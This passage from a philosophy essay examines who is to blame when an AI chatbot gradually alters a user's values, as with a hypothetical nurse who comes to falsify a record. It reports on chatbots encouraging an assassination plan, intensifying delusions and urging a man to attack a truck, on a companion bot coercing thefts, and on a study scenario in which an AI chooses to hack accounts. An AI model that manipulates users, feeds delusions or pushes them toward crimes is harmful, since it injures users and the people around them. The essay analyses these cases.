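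Voinea and colleagues also argue that companies design companion chatbots to blur the line between fiction and reality. A chatbot may tell a user how much it missed her the day before, remember what she said last month, and appear in a window that looks just like her chats with friends. They conclude that a company can be morally responsible for harm that nobody intended, even if it cannot predict which user will be harmed. If grave harms keep recurring despite serious efforts to prevent them, a company may have to withdraw the product.

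The argument works best for the suicides and violent plans that Voinea and colleagues open with, because a single message about suicide can alert a company. They set aside long-term effects on users' self-conception and behaviour, which are what matter in Joan's case. She never sends an alarming message, so the company would have to look for the change by comparing conversations many months apart.

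How much effort a company owes depends on what it has reason to suspect. Before anyone had shown that a chatbot could change people's moral judgments, the operator of Joan's assistant might have had a fair excuse for not checking. That excuse would be weaker once the operator had read experiments like those of Teng and colleagues. The operator could ask volunteers the same questions about honesty every few months and compare their answers with those of nurses who do not use the assistant. If it found a drift and kept quiet, its position would be much like that of Smith's doctor. It would also be reckless to go on training the assistant to keep people talking.

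But if good arguments changed Joan's mind, the company may have done nothing wrong by letting her hear them. The decision to make a false entry because of them would be her own.

### The user's earlier choices

Even if Joan had an excuse for the entry, she might be derivatively responsible for it, as a drunk driver is for a crash, because she chose to keep using the assistant. That depends on what she could have foreseen at the time. Millions of people use a chatbot for paperwork and company, and few have reason to expect that it will make them lie to patients.

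Blomberg thinks a drunk driver is usually less to blame than a murderer because the driver was only reckless. A man who got drunk in order to run people over would be fully to blame for their deaths, even though he had lost control by the time he hit them. Similarly, someone who talked to a chatbot every night to rid himself of his scruples about cheating pensioners could not use the chatbot's influence as an excuse. He would resemble Chuck, who set out to rid himself of his mixed feelings about cruelty.

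Users also help create the chatbots that influence them. Voinea and colleagues describe Ayrin, a 28-year-old woman who set up ChatGPT as a boyfriend called Leo and chose his personality. ChatGPT added details to the story, including two other lovers. If a user asked for a companion who despised weakness and later came to despise it himself, he would have chosen part of what influenced him. Voinea and colleagues reply that companies deliberately make it hard for users to keep such a fiction separate from their lives. This difficulty lowers what we can expect of a lonely teenager more than what we can expect of an adult who wrote the character.

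If a friend told Joan in week 20 that she had started making excuses for small lies, her decision to keep using the assistant would count against her more than her decision to sign up. But her standard for judging the assistant's influence drifted as that influence grew. Joan can hardly be blamed for an early choice made in ignorance, and a late choice may be excusable because she judged by the drifted standard.

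### Whether a company can blame its users

In *Manipulation and Moral Standing* (2012), Patrick Todd asks whether Diana could blame Ernie for a murder she designed him to commit. It seems outrageous that she could. A hard-line compatibilist can answer that Ernie is blameworthy but Diana lacks the moral standing to blame him, as a habitual burglar lacks the standing to scold another burglar.

Todd tries to rule out this answer by replacing Diana with a morally perfect God who plans the murder for a greater good. God is not a hypocrite and has done nothing wrong, so Todd thinks God cannot have lost his standing to blame. Yet it still seems wrong for God to blame Ernie. Todd concludes that the best explanation is that Ernie is not blameworthy, because compatibilism is false.

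Matheson first replies that Diana cannot blame Ernie in good faith, because someone who knowingly brings about a murderous intention has to some extent approved of it. As for God, many compatibilists doubt that a perfect being could cause a murder at all. Second, Matheson suggests that a manipulator may be complicit, as a co-conspirator is. Third, he argues that people who manipulate someone lose the standing to blame them, even if they have no other fault. For example, Lorraine gradually turns Randy against Ken by lying to him and repeating Ken's remarks out of context, until Randy hits Ken. Randy seems free and blameworthy on any ordinary theory, but Lorraine is in no position to reproach him.

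Matheson considers a Diana who assembles Ernie's zygote without knowing what he will do. She causes his whole life, yet it seems fine for her to blame him. This is a good reason to think that Todd's argument depends on the manipulation and not on determinism. King makes the related point that if Ernie were simply innocent, everyone's blame would be equally misplaced, but blame from the person who manipulated him seems especially wrong.

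King thinks people can lose their standing to blame someone without doing anything wrong. In his example, Charlie knows that Linus is trying to lose weight and takes him to dinner next to an excellent ice cream shop, where Linus gives in. Linus's family might fairly hold him to his promise, but if Charlie scolds him, Linus can reply that Charlie brought him there.

A company that blames its users for what they do after talking to its chatbot may be in a similar position. If it trained the assistant to make nurses less honest, it resembles Lorraine and lacks the standing to reproach Joan. If it only rewarded long conversations, the matter is less clear. On McKenna's account, a manipulator loses her standing because she intended to cause wrongdoing, and this company had no such intention. On King's view, the company could lose its standing by knowingly exposing Joan to the influence. If it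 did not know that its product affected anyone's honesty, it resembles the Diana who did not know what Ernie would do.

None of this gives Joan a defence against her patient, who had no part in shaping her. Nor does it make the company's account of events false. A lawyer defending the company against a claim for damages does nothing wrong by pointing out that Joan wrote the entry. We should be more suspicious if the company uses that fact to suggest that its own conduct needs no examination, because Joan's guilt would not reduce the company's.

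### Whom people blame when an AI is involved

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested how people assign blame to humans and AI systems. In five online experiments, British and American participants read about someone's bank accounts being hacked and rated each party on separate scales from 0 to 100. The table gives the average blame in two of the experiments, each with about 160 participants.

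| What happened | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The human told the AI to make money by hacking accounts | 87 | 47 |
| The human told the AI to make money, and the AI chose hacking | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |
| The AI told the human to make money by hacking accounts, and the human did it | 87 | 57 |
| The AI told the human to make money, and the human chose hacking | 94 | 26 |

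Participants blamed humans more than AIs for doing the same thing. Humans got a blame score of 87 whether they gave the order to hack or carried it out, while AIs got 57 for giving the order and 47 for carrying it out. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less autonomous, so an order seems to compel it in a way it would not compel a person.

In the fourth story, people gave the human and the AI 144 points together, so they were not dividing a fixed total. But other results look more like sharing. When Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out, blame for the user who had asked only for money fell from 50 to 28, even though the user had done exactly the same thing. Participants may have treated blame as a fixed total (the pie fallacy), or they may have thought that the user's request mattered less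 in a longer chain of events.

In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had either ignored safety tests or never run them. Participants gave the developer a large causal role and judged both failings similarly. Adding the developer lowered their ratings of the user, especially when the user had not asked for anything illegal, but barely affected their ratings of the AI. Participants readily blamed both the AI and its developer, so they did not see the "responsibility gap" that worries some philosophers, in which an AI acts so independently that nobody can be held responsible for the harm.

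The last two rows of the table are closest to Joan's case, because in them the AI influences the human. But the AI only gives an instruction, and participants may have assumed that the human could easily refuse. Murray and Lombrozo found that people hold someone less responsible for an act if another person manipulated him into it. Carro and Lagnado did not test a user whose values an AI had changed, so the near-total blame for the human in their stories is weak evidence of how people would judge Joan.

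### Brainwashing as a criminal defence

After the trial of Patricia Hearst, American lawyers had a debate much like the philosophers'. A radical group kidnapped Hearst, a 19-year-old heiress, in 1974 and kept her blindfolded in a closet for weeks. Two months after the kidnapping, she helped the group rob a bank. Her lawyers argued that she had acted under duress, and psychiatrists testified about brainwashing, but in 1976 the jury convicted her.

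In 1978 the law professor Richard Delgado proposed a new defence for people like Hearst. A serious crime normally requires a guilty mind, such as an intention to steal. Delgado argued that a brainwashed person's intention really belongs to the captors who put it there. Joshua Dressler replied that a defendant who knows what she is doing and wants to do it has the guilty mind that the law requires. If courts excused her because of where her wishes came from, he thought, they would have no good reason to convict people whose wishes came from poverty or a violent home. He warned that Delgado's proposal could lead to a determinist legal system.

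Dressler was in effect using the no-difference premise as McKenna does. He assumed that courts must convict ordinary offenders and concluded that they must convict Hearst as well. A bypassing theorist can resist this by pointing to how quickly her captors worked and the methods they used, which most people with a bad upbringing have not experienced. That defence would not depend on Delgado's claim that the intention belonged to somebody else, or on the captors being guilty of anything.

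Courts have generally not adopted Delgado's defence, but a person's history can still affect the sentence. In 2002 Lee Boyd Malvo, who was 17, and John Allen Muhammad, an older man who had become a father figure to him, shot and killed ten people around Washington. Malvo's lawyers argued that Muhammad had indoctrinated him so thoroughly that he was legally insane. The jury rejected this and convicted him of murder, but chose life imprisonment over a death sentence. Another jury sentenced Muhammad to death. Both verdicts were consistent with the two sharing guilt for the killings.

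In a CAFE podcast, the former prosecutor Preet Bharara and the law professor Nita Farahany discuss an imaginary nurse who steals medicines for people in poverty. She is in love with a chatbot that helped her and coerced her into the thefts. If the chatbot threatened her, she might plead duress, although that defence usually requires a threat of death or serious injury. If it instead made her want to steal, duress would not fit her case, and her lawyers would need something like Delgado's defence.

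### Chatbots in criminal and civil cases

On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had discussed his plan with an AI companion on Replika, which encouraged him. He pleaded guilty and became the first person convicted of treason in Britain in 40 years. In 2023 a judge sentenced him to nine years, to begin in a secure hospital. The judge found that Chail had homicidal thoughts, and had acted on them, before he became psychotic, although Above the Law headlined its story *Man Lets AI Chatbot Talk Him Into Assassination Attempt*. Chail had been using the chatbot for only a few weeks, and while it may have strengthened his resolve, it was not the source of his aim.

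Some other cases are more about helping someone commit a crime than about changing what they wanted. *When The AI Says To Kill*, McHugh's 2026 feature in the magazine Noema, begins with a case from before chatbots. In 1993 James Perry, a street preacher who had never killed anyone, murdered three people while following at least 20 instructions from a manual called *Hit Man*. Juries convicted Perry and the man who had hired him. The manual's publisher later settled a lawsuit by the victims' families, but the settlement did not reduce either man's guilt.

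Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, after seeing conversations between ChatGPT and an account linked to Phoenix Ikner (Ars Technica, *Florida probes ChatGPT role in mass shooting*, 2026). Ikner was awaiting trial in April 2026 over a shooting at Florida State University that killed two people and wounded six. *When AI advice enters a murder case* (Man, 2026) quotes Uthmeier as saying that prosecutors would charge a person with murder for giving the same advice. OpenAI says ChatGPT was not responsible for the shooting.

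Uthmeier's comparison leaves out what the adviser knew and intended. Under an Act of 1861, which Kaiserman (2021) quotes in *Against Accomplice Liability*, anyone who aids, counsels or procures a serious crime can be tried and punished in England as a principal offender. But a human accomplice normally has to intend to help, or at least know what the other person is planning. It is disputed whether a chatbot can do either, and OpenAI's staff may have known nothing about the conversations at the time. Sheppard (2026), in *Who's guilty when AI helps kill?*, considers whether existing ideas of criminal liability are adequate when a system without human intent helps with a violent crime.

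South Korean prosecutors allege that Kim So-young asked ChatGPT which combinations of drugs and alcohol could kill, then gave drugged drinks to three men, two of whom died. Jezebel's *Seriously, Please Stop Using AI to Plan Your Murders* reports that her lawyers call the deaths accidental. If the allegation is true, ChatGPT gave her information she wanted, and she would have no excuse under any of the theories about engineered values.

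Other cases involve delusions. *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) reports on a lawsuit by the heirs of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old Connecticut woman whose son killed her and then himself. The heirs allege that ChatGPT intensified his delusions. According to The New Republic, Google's Gemini convinced Jonathan Gavalas that federal agents were watching him to hide evidence of AI consciousness, then told him to destroy a truck at Miami airport that supposedly carried a humanoid robot. The reporter Peter Beck writes that Gavalas went there with knives and tactical gear. No truck appeared, so he did not carry out the attack.

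Someone who attacks a truck because he believes in a conspiracy has a familiar excuse, since he is badly mistaken about the facts and may be seriously ill. Joan, by contrast, knows exactly when she gave the antibiotic, so none of these cases tests whether someone is excused if a chatbot gradually changes what she cares about. Threat-assessment specialists told Mother Jones (2026) that chatbots can speed up violent thinking, and that attackers gain a feeling of power from the technical help. That feeling is closer to a change in motive. OpenAI and other companies deny that their products cause harm.

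Civil courts can hold a company liable without finding that it intended anything. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) cites a California ruling that a negligent defendant's conduct must be a "substantial factor" in bringing about the harm. More than one party can meet that test. In Anglo-American criminal law, by contrast, what Blomberg calls the autonomy doctrine holds that a person's free and informed act can break the connection between someone else's earlier conduct and the harm. A company could use it to argue that everything after the conversation was the user's doing. Blomberg accepts that there may be legal reasons for the doctrine but rejects it as a rule about moral blame.

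Chatbots leave a written record, so in one respect courts can judge them more easily than the neuroscientists in philosophers' thought experiments. Joan's conversations would show whether she or the assistant first made light of small lies, and how it replied in the week when a patient's daughter thanked her for her honesty. But defendants may not want anyone to read their chats. A 2026 Longreads summary of Evan Ratliff's Bloomberg Businessweek article reports that lawyers have tried to seal clients' chats by comparing them to conversations with an attorney. If Joan's lawyers succeeded, they would also hide the best evidence that the assistant had changed her.
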